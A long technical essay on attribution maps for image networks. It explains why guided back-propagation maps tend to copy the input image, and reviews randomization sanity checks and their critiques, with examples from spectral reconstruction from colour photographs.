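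One can run this test on a full-sized architecture by training it to imitate the linear regression and comparing its maps with the rows of the matrix. For a network trained on real spectra, one can still examine which colours affect the estimate of each band. *FuseVis* offers a convenient display for this, the "guidance image", which shows the derivative of every output pixel with respect to the input pixel at the same position. For spectra, this means 93 numbers per pixel, one for each pair of band and colour. A large derivative with respect to red for a band near 700 nanometres would show that the estimate depends on red, but not that the red sensor detects much light there, since the network may have learned that the band usually rises and falls with others that the sensor does detect.

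The same algebra constrains any deep network whose estimated spectrum, seen through the camera's sensitivities, always gives back the recorded colour at each pixel. Changing a neighbouring pixel can't alter a pixel's recorded colour, so it can only change the estimated spectrum there in a way the camera can't detect. For the toy camera, the only such changes are multiples of (0, 1, −1, 1). If brightening a neighbour raises band 2 by 0.1, it must lower band 3 by 0.1 and raise band 4 by 0.1. The gradients of the bands must balance this way at every neighbouring pixel, but GBP maps need not, because GBP may discard the negative effect on band 3.

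Real networks usually violate the condition to some degree. According to Finlayson and colleagues, even AWAN, which won the 2020 spectral reconstruction challenge and was trained with a penalty for colour errors, doesn't reproduce colours exactly. They propose replacing the part of the estimate that the camera determines with its correct value, and they prove that this never increases the squared error, essentially because the two parts of a spectrum are perpendicular and their squared errors add. After this correction, one can also subtract the known linear part from the gradient. The remainder shows which pixels influence the network's estimate of the part of the spectrum that the camera can't detect.

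### How far context reaches

The accuracy of networks of different sizes suggests how much of an output pixel's surroundings a map should highlight. In *HSCNN* (2017), Xiong, Shi and colleagues trained networks with three, five, seven and nine layers of 3 by 3 kernels to turn colour images into spectra. The five-layer network had the lowest error, although each of its output pixels can depend on only 11 by 11 input pixels. For coded-aperture measurements, ten layers, with a receptive field of 21 by 21 pixels, did better than five or fifteen. Xiong and colleagues explain that a colour photograph preserves spatial detail and loses mainly spectral detail, whereas the coded aperture keeps more spectral detail but blurs the image.

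Some context did help with colour images. Networks with 1 by 1 kernels, which process each pixel separately, had much larger errors than the five-layer network with 3 by 3 kernels. They also have far fewer weights, but adding layers made almost no difference to their errors, so their size probably doesn't explain the gap. The poorer results of the deeper 3 by 3 networks are harder to interpret, because extra layers widen the receptive field but also make training more difficult.

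On this evidence, a colour-to-spectrum network should have a saliency map concentrated within a few pixels of the centre. Finlayson and colleagues provide further support, reporting that A++, which always assigns the same spectrum to the same colour, recovers spectra more accurately than many leading deep networks. If so, either the surroundings contribute little on the usual data sets or the networks use them badly. Modern networks with attention can use the whole image, but a larger receptive field doesn't show that they benefit from it.

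For the coded aperture, a saliency map of the network alone would be incomplete, because Xiong and colleagues first use a conventional algorithm to turn the measurement into a rough spectral image, which the network then refines. The backward pass would have to continue through that algorithm to reach the detector pixels, where the streak should appear.

A map that shows context doesn't necessarily mean the network has recognised an object or material. Fu and colleagues tested MST++, which won the 2022 challenge, on new versions of the challenge's validation images. They changed only the simulated noise and the JPEG compression, and the mean relative error rose from 0.170 to 0.460. Without compression it was still 0.362. They conclude that the network had adapted to the challenge's settings, which the organisers had kept secret. JPEG compression alters neighbouring pixels together in 8 by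 8 blocks, so influence from nearby pixels could come partly from traces of compression. Comparing the maps for compressed and uncompressed copies of a photograph would help to test this.

### Changes in brightness

If no pixel saturates, doubling a photograph's exposure doubles every pixel value and should double the estimated spectrum without changing its shape. Lin and Finlayson found that the leading networks of the 2018 challenge essentially lacked this property. Stiebel and Merhof (2020), in *Brightness Invariant Deep Spectral Super-Resolution*, report that the 2020 leaders were more robust but still sensitive to brightness, and they attribute the improvement to training data with more varied intensities. They give the example of video monitoring, where a patient moving towards or away from a lamp may trigger a false alarm.

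A gradient map can expose this failure without a second photograph. Write xⱼ for the input values and y for one output value. If y always scales with the exposure, then

Σⱼ xⱼ ∂y/∂xⱼ = y

The left side is the rate at which y changes as the whole photograph brightens. If it equals 0.8y, a 1% increase in exposure raises the estimate by 0.8%. In the toy camera, the correct map for band 2 gives 0.6 × ⅔ − 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.3, which equals the estimate. The GBP map that lost the red channel gives 0.4 and would wrongly suggest that the network fails the check. The check covers only small changes around the current exposure, so a network could pass it and still give wrong estimates for a much darker photograph.

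ReLU networks without constant terms, like the earlier two-input example, pass automatically, but most networks have them. Stiebel and Merhof propose a remedy that works with any architecture. Before the network runs, they divide the three colour values at each pixel by their length, √(R² + G² + B²), so only the proportions remain. Afterwards, they rescale the predicted spectrum to fit the recorded colour.

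Brightening a neighbouring pixel without changing its colour now has no effect, so in a correct map its three weights, each multiplied by the corresponding colour value, must sum to zero. A neighbour with the colour (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) could have the weights (0.01, −0.02, 0), for example. Unless its weights are all zero, every neighbour has both positive and negative ones. A display that keeps only positive values would make this response to colour look like a response to brightness. The remedy also removes differences in brightness from the network's input, so a grey wall produces the same input with or without a neutral shadow across it. Stiebel and Merhof regard the lost information as irrelevant to the spectrum and useful only for reducing noise.

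### What maps can reveal about metamers

No map can separate true metamers in an ordinary colour photograph, but a gradient map can help predict how much a network's estimates will differ for near-metamers. In the scene with the real and fake peppers, the two recorded colours differ only in blue, by two levels out of 255. Suppose the true spectra differ by 0.2 in some red band. To reproduce that difference from the blue channel alone, the network would need a derivative of 0.2 ÷ (2/255), or about 25. If the map shows 0.5 instead, the two estimates will differ by about 0.004. But a network with a derivative of 25 would be hard to use, because an error of one level in blue would move its estimate by 0.1.

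Fu and colleagues simulated a real camera lens that blurs each wavelength band by a different amount, so two scenes that would otherwise be metamers produce slightly different photographs. They trained MST++ with randomly generated metamers, with and without the lens simulation. Adding the simulation reduced the average angle between predicted and true spectra on three data sets, from 0.380 to 0.167 radians, from 0.240 to 0.085 and from 0.221 to 0.113. Training with the lens but without the metamers did not help. A faithful map for the network trained with both should show influence from neighbouring pixels within the reach of the lens blur, especially near edges. The blur gives those pixels physical information about the spectrum, whereas with a perfect lens their influence could only reflect what usually appears together in the training data.

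Such learned associations can fail when the data changes. With identical simulated cameras, MST++ had an average angle of 0.061 radians on one data set when trained on it and 0.370 when trained on another. A map may correctly show that the network relies on a certain colour or neighbour, but it doesn't show whether that reliance will work in a new place.

Gradient maps also omit assumptions that are the same for every photograph. *SpectralGS* (2026) trains its method by checking whether the spectra it produces reproduce the colour image. This check imposes only three conditions on each spectrum, so the method offers an optional refinement with a fixed correction to the red edge, the steep rise in the light reflected by plants near 700 nanometres. Any part of such a correction that adds the same amount regardless of the input has a derivative of zero, so it could change the estimate considerably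 without appearing in the map.

Drawing several reconstructions from the same measurement gives more direct evidence of ambiguity. Hazineh and colleagues did this by starting their diffusion model from different random noise. The variation at each pixel correlated with the actual error at 0.80 in simulation and 0.69 with their prototype camera. Their model also distinguished real fruit from fake fruit of nearly identical colour, which they attribute to the way the lens spreads light. For ordinary photographs, variation between reconstructions would reveal metamers only if the model had learned that one colour can have several spectra. Fu and colleagues find that existing data sets contain very few examples of this.

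## Why guided back-propagation maps resemble the input image

A correct saliency map for the camera with a diffraction grating is a star of separate points that looks nothing like the photograph, but most published guided back-propagation (GBP) maps look like line drawings of the input. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, by Nie, Zhang and Patel, argues that this resemblance comes from the method itself, because GBP partly reconstructs the input image and would do so even with an untrained network.

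### Random filters reproduce the patch

One image patch is enough to show the effect. Suppose a network applies N filters to the patch, passes each result through a ReLU, and outputs a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs. The filter and output weights are all drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let x be the patch as a list of numbers, and let ‖x‖ be its length, the square root of the sum of their squares.

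An inactive ReLU blocks the signal under GBP, so a filter counts only if it responds positively to the patch. Each filter splits into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. The part along the patch is a·x/‖x‖, where a is a random number from the same Gaussian distribution, and the filter responds positively exactly when a is positive. The other part doesn't affect the response, so it points in all directions equally often and averages to zero. This leaves only the average of a, with negative values counted as zero:

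∫₀^∞ a · e^(−a²/2) / √(2π) da = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

Each filter therefore contributes 0.40 times x/‖x‖ on average, counting the half of the filters that don't respond. Among those that do, the average is 0.80 times x/‖x‖.

The output weights determine whether the contributions add up or cancel. GBP sets the negative ones to zero, and the average is then also 0.40. The map is therefore about N × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16N times x/‖x‖, a scaled copy of the patch. The plain gradient keeps output weights of both signs, so the contributions cancel on average. The deconvnet rule also keeps only positive output weights, but it includes filters that didn't respond, and the average of all the filters is zero.

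With a limited number of filters, the cancellation is incomplete and leaves noise. In any one direction at right angles to the patch, the noise has a standard deviation of √N/2 for GBP and √(N/2) for the plain gradient.

| Filters, N | GBP signal along the patch | GBP noise per direction | Plain gradient noise per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 256 | 40.7 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
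| 1,024 | 163.0 | 16.0 | 22.6 |

Quadrupling the number of filters quadruples the signal but only doubles the noise. A larger patch needs more filters because it has more directions for noise. Nie and colleagues estimate that for patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of 1,000 filters are enough to bring the error in the average filter below 0.1.

The small kernels of a convolutional network therefore matter. In their experiments, GBP produced a recognisable picture of a cat from a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, while the plain gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. GBP also produced noise when they replaced the convolution with a fully connected layer of 4,096 units, each connected to the whole photograph. Even 70,000 such units on a smaller photograph gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

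### What the theorem assumes

The full theorem extends this to a whole image by adding up the overlapping patches. It assumes independent Gaussian weights with mean zero, many filters, and patches of equal length, and it ignores the image border. Under these conditions, the GBP map is approximately the input image, whichever output it is computed for.

Photographs don't have patches of equal length, because a bright patch is longer than a dark one. GBP divides each patch by its length, which has a visible effect. Take a row of pixels that jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, and random filters three pixels wide:

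| | Far from the edge | Two before | One before | One after | Two after | Far from the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected GBP map, up to scale | 1.73 | 1.26 | 0.77 | 2.27 | 1.86 | 1.73 |

Both flat areas have the same value in the map, although one is nine times as bright as the other, and only the edge between them stands out. GBP can therefore turn a photograph into something like a line drawing even when the network is untrained.

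The Gaussian assumption matters less. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proves a similar result for any zero-mean filters that point in all directions equally often, and extends it to other rules that remove negative signals, including Rectified Gradient.

Nie and colleagues argue that depth matters little in random networks, because the backward signals arriving at the first hidden layer are still roughly independent Gaussian numbers and the same reasoning applies. In a random VGG-16, GBP reproduced the fine detail of the cat photograph. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that the signals are no longer independent of the activations once GBP has rectified them in higher layers. They prove that, when the filters have equal length and are at right angles to one another, a backward signal resembling the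 layer's activations brings the map closer to the input than a random signal does. In VGG-16, the map tended to become more similar to the photograph as they applied the guided rule to more layers, starting from the top.

Adding max pooling to the random network hardly changed the GBP map or the gradient, but it turned the deconvnet's map from noise into a recognisable picture. The largest value in a pooling window usually comes from an active unit, so the switches that record its position restrict the backward signal mostly to active units, much as GBP's activity condition does. This is consistent with the deconvnet's earlier failure without switches.

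### How training changes the result

Trained filters no longer point in all directions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Nie and colleagues describe "dead zones", groups of patches that no filter responds to. For example, filters in the first layer of a trained classifier mostly detect edges, so flat patches tend to disappear from the map.

This filtering doesn't necessarily make the map an explanation. If the filters are still random but each one's weights sum to zero, as in a simple edge detector, the same derivation gives the patch minus its average brightness, again divided by its length. GBP still copies the input, but only the part that the filters can detect.

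Nie and colleagues tested which layers do the filtering by loading the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and leaving the later layers random. Each additional trained convolutional layer removed more of the background from the map. Once all the convolutional layers were trained, training the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference. In a second test, they made a single layer random and kept the rest trained. A random first layer blurred the map, a random middle layer brought back much of the background, and a random late convolutional layer had little visible effect.

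They also compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. In both the random and the trained network, the average distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for GBP. They trace GBP's insensitivity in the trained network to the first fully connected layer, where the weights of two units they examined had very similar distributions. This is only a partial explanation, because two units with similar weight distributions can still apply those weights to different inputs.

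Another test used an adversarial example, a photograph of a panda altered too slightly to notice but enough to make the network label it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the GBP map hardly changed at all. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of classes because it involves only one photograph, and the panda's outline might have remained relevant to the wrong label.

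The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the theorem does. In Nie and colleagues' tests, trained convolutional layers determined which parts of the image survived in the GBP map. Those layers also contribute to the network's decisions, which weakens their claim that GBP is in principle unrelated to those decisions. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that GBP maps resembled the photographs less in a trained VGG-16 than in a random one. Training reduces the copying, but the maps still show little of how the last layers choose between classes.

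### Information kept from the forward pass

Mahendran and Vedaldi had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier by examining the inputs to the backward pass. Besides the seed, the backward pass uses a record of which ReLUs were active in the forward pass and where any pooling maxima occurred. This record is the same whichever output is being explained.

One experiment with the classifier AlexNet used a photograph of a house and changed the seed while keeping the forward record fixed. One seed selected the most active unit in a layer, another selected a random unit, and a third was a random positive mixture of all the units. The resulting saliency maps barely differed, particularly when the backward pass started from a deep layer, so the forward record determined most of each map.

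They compare this record to the phase in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phase determines where each wave's peaks lie, and the amplitude is the wave's strength. Keeping the phases and randomising the amplitudes leaves the edges of the image recognisable. The forward record similarly contains where units responded but not how strongly. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues later found that starting the backward pass from only the strongest 10% of a high layer's activations gave nearly the same map as starting from the weakest 10% of its positive activations.

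Mahendran and Vedaldi also trained networks to reconstruct photographs from AlexNet's output, aided by the ReLU states, the pooling positions or both from the forward pass. The error with both was 46% lower than with the ReLU states alone and 15% lower than with the positions alone, so the positions were more informative in that network. Many image-to-image networks have no pooling, but they keep ReLU states at full resolution. A layer with 64 channels records 64 on-or-off states for every pixel, while an ordinary colour photograph has 24 bits per pixel, so the states may contain ample information to redraw the input.

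The plain gradient uses the same record, and its maps also changed little when Mahendran and Vedaldi changed the seed. This probably doesn't contradict the large distances between classes that Nie and colleagues measured, because two noisy maps can highlight the same general area and still differ greatly from pixel to pixel.

### Whether later layers still matter

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, give another reason why a map might ignore the choice of output. Several attribution methods split the signal at each unit among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions. This amounts to multiplying the signal by a matrix without negative entries. Take a layer with two units and the matrix

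A = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A signal of (1, 0) becomes (0.7, 0.3) and a signal of (0, 1) becomes (0.4, 0.6). After four such layers, the two results are (0.575, 0.425) and (0.567, 0.433), so it hardly matters which unit the signal started from. The product of the matrices approaches rank one, which means that it sends every signal in the same direction and changes only its size. Sixt and colleagues prove this for long products of non-negative matrices, apart from some exceptional cases.

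This proof doesn't cover GBP. GBP's matrices contain the network's ordinary weights, many of which are negative, and negative entries can keep signals pointing in different directions. For example, the matrix [1 −1; 1 1] turns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are still at right angles. GBP also rectifies the signal between layers, so its backward pass isn't a fixed product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues say this rectification causes a different failure, and refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

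Their experiments do include GBP. They started the backward pass from pairs of random signals and measured the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 when two signals point in the same direction. On VGG-16 and the classifier ResNet-50, they report values of at least 0.99 for every method except DeepLIFT and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation that is equivalent to the gradient multiplied by the input. The methods that converged, including GBP, also gave almost identical maps for the correct class and a random one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, discusses choices that authors leave unstated and there uses GBP as its example of a method with a modified backward rule that fails tests based on random weights.

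Later layers still affect the map somewhat, though. Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of making them random. They kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and only the first row and column of each convolutional kernel. The maps lost much of their content. Random weights may leave a map intact because they still give the layer below a broad mixture of positive signals, and setting most of the weights to zero prevents this.

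### What this means for output images

None of these experiments used a network whose output is an image, but the derivation for random filters extends to one. Suppose an untrained network has a 3 by 3 convolution with many random filters, a ReLU, and a second 3 by 3 convolution that produces the output. Each output pixel depends on nine positions in the hidden layer, and each position is computed from a 3 by 3 patch of the input. GBP adds up copies of these nine overlapping patches. The central pixel of the receptive field is in all nine patches, while each corner pixel is in only one. If the patches have similar norms, the map is therefore the input image multiplied by a window that falls from 9 at the centre to 1 at the corners.

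Such a map looks as though the network relies more on nearby edges than on distant ones, as one would expect of a good restoration network. If the network also adds a correction to its input, the spike from the identity path makes the centre even brighter.

The map also copies the input's colours. For a uniform area with the colour of one of the peppers discussed earlier, the expected guided map of an untrained spectral network has red, green and blue values in the ratio 86 : 21 : 10, the same as in the photograph. This holds for all 31 bands, including those in the blue part of the spectrum. Someone who saw only a red band's map might wrongly conclude that the network had learned to estimate red light from the red channel.

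In an untrained network, guided back-propagation gives the same expected map for seeds of 1 and −1, because the random output weights are positive as often as negative. With the plain gradient, changing the seed's sign only changes the map's sign. If a trained network's two guided maps look almost alike, they may therefore mostly show the input. They could also look alike because the units that raise the estimate respond to the same pixels as the units that lower it, so the similarity suggests that the maps mostly show the input but doesn't prove it.

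In the convolutional layers of classifiers, Sixt and colleagues measured the similarity of backward signals separately at each position, by comparing them across channels. Two signals can therefore be very similar at each position but strong in different places. In an image-to-image network, the choice of output pixel should still affect where the map is bright, since the map can't extend beyond that pixel's receptive field. The choice of band is more likely to have little effect. If the signals converge as strongly as in the classifiers, the maps for 31 bands at one pixel could be nearly identical even if the network estimates each band differently.

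Copying is also harder to notice when the network's output is an image. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and the map shows the fence behind the dog, that is a warning sign. In a network that sharpens or smooths the photograph, an output pixel beside the fence may well depend on the fence's edge. The smoothing network described earlier, for instance, took most of its information from within the object's boundary. A faithful map and a copy of the input would both show the edge, so seeing it does little to distinguish them. If a faithful map shows the edge nine times in ten and a copy always does, seeing it multiplies the odds that the map is faithful by 0.9.

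The evidence is stronger when the correct map differs from the input's edges, as with the grating camera, because a copy of the photograph would not reproduce the relation between distance and wavelength.

### What a partly copied map can still locate

Defenders of GBP can accept that the map copies the input and still find it useful, provided that it copies the right parts. Zheng and colleagues, for example, interpret the map as the input information that the network used, rather than as a score for each pixel. A pixel with a large value does not necessarily have a large effect, but the network probably filtered out any feature that is missing from the map.

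A measurement by Mahendran and Vedaldi supports this. They used saliency maps to separate the main object from the background in 4,276 photographs, with an automatic segmentation method to fill in the outline. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true objects, divided by the area covered by either.

| Map used to start the segmentation | Average score, AlexNet |
|---|---|
| The same central blob for every photograph | 46.3% |
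| Deconvnet | 48.3% |
| GBP | 55.6% |
| Plain gradient | 57.1% |

More than half of the object categories were not among AlexNet's training classes, so the maps located objects in general and not just familiar ones. But the plain gradient did slightly better than GBP, so GBP's sharper maps didn't locate objects more accurately. Like the localisation test of Simonyan and colleagues, the task doesn't show what information the network used.

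Zheng and colleagues tested whether GBP maps contain enough information for the classifier to use. They rescaled the maps to the range of ordinary photographs and gave them to the classifier as input. The classifier was more often right about photographs for which the evidence for the original class stayed close to its original level than about those for which it changed sharply. Zheng and colleagues also planted hidden triggers, patterns that made the network choose a particular class, and report that the maps highlighted them. A visible trigger with sharp edges would also stand out in a simple copy of the input, but one of the four kinds of trigger was a slight distortion of the whole photograph, which has no sharp outline.

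Sixt and colleagues accept that a map that ignores the later layers may be good enough for some uses, such as locating signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and the whole brain is affected. A guided map of a restoration network might similarly help to find image structures that its early layers respond to. To determine which of those structures changed a particular output value, one would still need to alter them and run the network again.

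## Randomization tests and the dispute over them

If guided back-propagation (GBP) mostly copies the input image, its maps should change little when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this for GBP and several other attribution methods. The plain gradient passed the tests and GBP failed. Later papers dispute how much this failure proves, and nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from classifiers.

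### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the maps before and after. Adebayo and colleagues started at the output layer and worked down, recomputing the map at each step until all the weights were random. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest trained. Their main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also used small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

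The label test trains a new network on the training images with their labels shuffled. A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising them. Adebayo and colleagues trained the network until it got more than 95% of the training images right, although it did no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

| Similarity measure | What it compares |
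|---|---|
| Rank correlation of absolute values | The order of the pixels by strength |
| Rank correlation of signed values | The order of the pixels from most negative to most positive |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Mean, variance and covariance in small windows |
| Correlation of histograms of gradients (HOG) | The directions of edges in the two maps |

In the weight test, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly. Adebayo and colleagues report that the GBP and guided Grad-CAM maps did not change in any of the networks, however many layers had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM has the same problem as GBP because it includes the GBP map. Nie and colleagues, however, did see a change in VGG-16, where giving a middle layer random weights brought back much of the background, so the degree of insensitivity probably varies between networks.

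Two other methods gave mixed results. Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Maps from both methods still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM between the integrated-gradients maps before and after randomization. GBP has no such multiplication, so its maps must keep the outline for another reason.

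In the label test, the GBP maps changed visibly but still had positive values over most of the digit. Someone who saw only the map from the network trained on shuffled labels could easily take it for a sensible explanation. An edge filter, which marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a network, produces similar pictures. Of the methods tested, GBP and its variants produced the maps most like the filter's.

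### From a failed test to a useless map

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that fails the randomization tests can't support tasks such as debugging, which need explanations faithful to the network or its training data. This conclusion depends on five premises, and critics have disputed all but the first.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| A map that explains a trained network must depend on what the network learned. | None of the main critics disputes this. |
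| Random weights change the network so much that a faithful map must change too. | Features from lower layers and skip connections can survive, and some layers matter little. |
| The similarity scores show how far the map depends on the weights. | Noise in a map also lowers the scores. |
| The results hold for other tasks. | GBP passes on tasks with two objects. |
| A method that fails the test can't identify what matters to the trained network. | GBP does well when researchers blur the parts of the image that it highlights. |

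### What random upper layers leave intact

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a network with random upper layers still has much in common with the trained one. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whether its weights are learned or random. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank for both networks. They saw this in VGG-16 when they kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomised the rest.

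Strong activations also tend to remain influential after randomization. Binder and colleagues consider two groups of activations that enter a unit with random weights. Suppose the groups are equally large and every activation in the strong group is at least ten times any activation in the weak group. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, their theorem implies that the weak group's total exceeds it with a probability of at most 3.2%. With four times as many weak activations, the limit is 6.3%. The same parts of the image therefore tend to dominate before and after randomization.

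This is a good reason not to expect a completely new map when only the upper layers are random. But it doesn't explain why GBP maps persist when every layer is random, since no learned features remain.

Skip connections are harder to dismiss because they have no weights to randomise. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the output of the classifier ResNet-34 and found that the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated with their earlier values, because a skip connection carried the signal around the layer. A nearly unchanged saliency map was therefore correct, since the network had barely changed.

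*Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025) raises the related possibility that some layers of an oversized, unpruned network may contribute so little that disturbing them hardly affects a map. The paper's U-Nets label road, vegetation and sky in driving scenes, using images with up to 25 spectral bands. The point is a remark, not an experimental result, but it is easy to check in any given network by randomising the layer and measuring how much the output changes. If the output stays almost the same, a stable map is no evidence against the method.

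### Noise improves the score

A method can get a low similarity score simply because its maps are noisy. Suppose two maps share exactly the same pattern, with a variance of 1, and each also contains its own random noise with a variance of 4. Their covariance is 1 and each has a total variance of 5. If their means are equal, their SSIM is approximately

2 × 1 / (5 + 5) = 0.2

Without the noise, the similarity between the saliency maps before and after randomization would be 1. The noise lowers it, so the method appears to pass the test even though the pattern it found is unchanged. Binder and colleagues prove that uncorrelated noise achieves nearly the best possible score, and they point out that the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise.

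Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the advantage that noise gives the plain gradient by averaging the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them. The gradient's SSIM rose strongly, while GBP's barely moved. The largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so noise accounts for little of that gap.

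Hedström and colleagues' other revision measures the entropy of a map's values instead of comparing maps pixel by pixel. Entropy is higher when the values are spread more evenly over their range. The score is the relative increase in entropy after all the weights are randomized, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.25. No method was consistently best across the networks and data sets. A drawback for image-to-image networks is that the measure ignores position, so a bright spot could move from one side of the map to the other without changing the entropy. Hedström and colleagues also justify the measure by the greater uncertainty of a random classifier's output, which has no direct counterpart in a network that estimates amounts of light.

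### The task can decide the result

In a picture of a single centred object, a trained network should rely on the object. A network with random weights may also respond to it most strongly, because there is little else in the picture. The two networks' saliency maps can then agree even if the attribution method works perfectly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) describes this as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images are used to test it.

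They therefore built tasks for which they knew that the correct map differed from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. A third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph in each pair determined the label. In the tasks with two objects, the plain and guided maps both highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from a random network's maps.

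These examples refute the claim that GBP maps never depend on the weights. They are weaker evidence that GBP is reliable, because Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, and the irrelevant object might have disappeared only because the trained lower layers had stopped responding to it. In that case, GBP could still be copying whatever those layers let through. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the two methods, since both can pass it.

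### Blurring the highlighted patches

Binder and colleagues also compared the methods without changing any weights. They replaced the 30 patches with the highest average map values, one after another, with blurred copies and measured how far the classifier's score fell. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, GBP clearly outperformed the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. This result would be surprising if GBP maps contained no information about what affects the network's output.

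But blurring favours any method that finds edges. A flat patch looks almost the same after blurring, so replacing it with a blurred copy can't change the score much. An edge filter wouldn't highlight flat patches either, but the comparison didn't include one. The result also contrasts with the retraining test by Kim and colleagues, in which GBP barely beat a random ranking.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomization changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Under this rule, a method whose maps change moderately passes, but one whose maps stay the same still fails.

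Papers from 2026 still use the test, often with these criticisms in mind. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and reports that one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports similarity after full randomization on two measures, which sometimes disagree. Two methods that first divide the photograph into regions kept a HOG correlation of about 0.86 on VGG-16 despite a low rank correlation, because the regions' outlines came from the photograph. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies the test to maps that resemble the output of an edge detector. After full randomization, the selected regions overlapped by only 4.2% of their combined area, so the resemblance did not mean that the maps ignored the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls passing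 the test necessary but not sufficient.

### Detectors and other regression outputs

Object detectors are closer to image-to-image networks than classifiers are, because they return many outputs, some of them measurements. For each object, a detector gives a class and the four coordinates of a box around it. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues explained both kinds of output with GBP, integrated gradients and a noise-averaged version of each in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). They scored the maps of 15 detections by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map of a fully randomized network still looked like the output of an edge filter. Higher scores mean greater sensitivity to the weights.

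| Detector | GBP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

GBP's top score, on EfficientDet-D0, is misleading because that model has no ReLUs, so GBP acted as the plain gradient. With random weights, SSD512's maps looked like the output of an edge filter. For Faster R-CNN, a checkerboard pattern in the GBP maps raised their SSIM. Padmanabhan and colleagues state in their results that all the methods pass the weight test, but in their conclusions that only EfficientDet-D0 produces maps that pass both tests.

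The label test used another version of SSD, trained with shuffled classes and random noise added to the box coordinates, which extends the idea of wrong labels to regression. The maps differed from those of the correctly trained detector, so every method was judged to have passed. However, some of the differences were only in texture and intensity. Intensity is weak evidence because two networks' maps can highlight the same pixels at different strengths.

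Adebayo and colleagues also include one regression network, which estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. For the X-ray they show, the GBP maps of the trained network and a fully random one are virtually indistinguishable. The network outputs a single number, though, so the example can't show what happens when the user chooses one of many output pixels.

A search of arXiv for papers since June 2024 found no randomization test of GBP on a network that returns an image. The closest published check is by Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) in *GNN-VIEW*, a tool for weather and ocean models that turn one grid of measurements into another. They compare the trained model's saliency maps with those of randomly weighted models and with the input itself, but they compute the maps with integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input rather than GBP.

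### Randomising an image-to-image network

The weight randomization test needs the same seed for the trained and random networks. If a user seeds every output pixel whose predicted value exceeds a threshold, randomizing the weights will change which pixels are selected, and that alone may change the map.

Randomising every weight is the best first step, because only this removes all the learned features. The trained network's saliency map can then be compared with the maps from several independently randomised versions. If it is as similar to those maps as they are to one another, training has had no detectable effect on it.

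Randomising parts of the network can show which learned weights the saliency map depends on. In a U-Net, randomising layers cumulatively from output to input is a poor guide, because a skip connection carries features from the first encoder block directly to the last decoder block, and those features remain learned until the last step. Randomising the first encoder block, the bottleneck and the decoder separately gives clearer results, provided that one also records how much each change alters the network's output.

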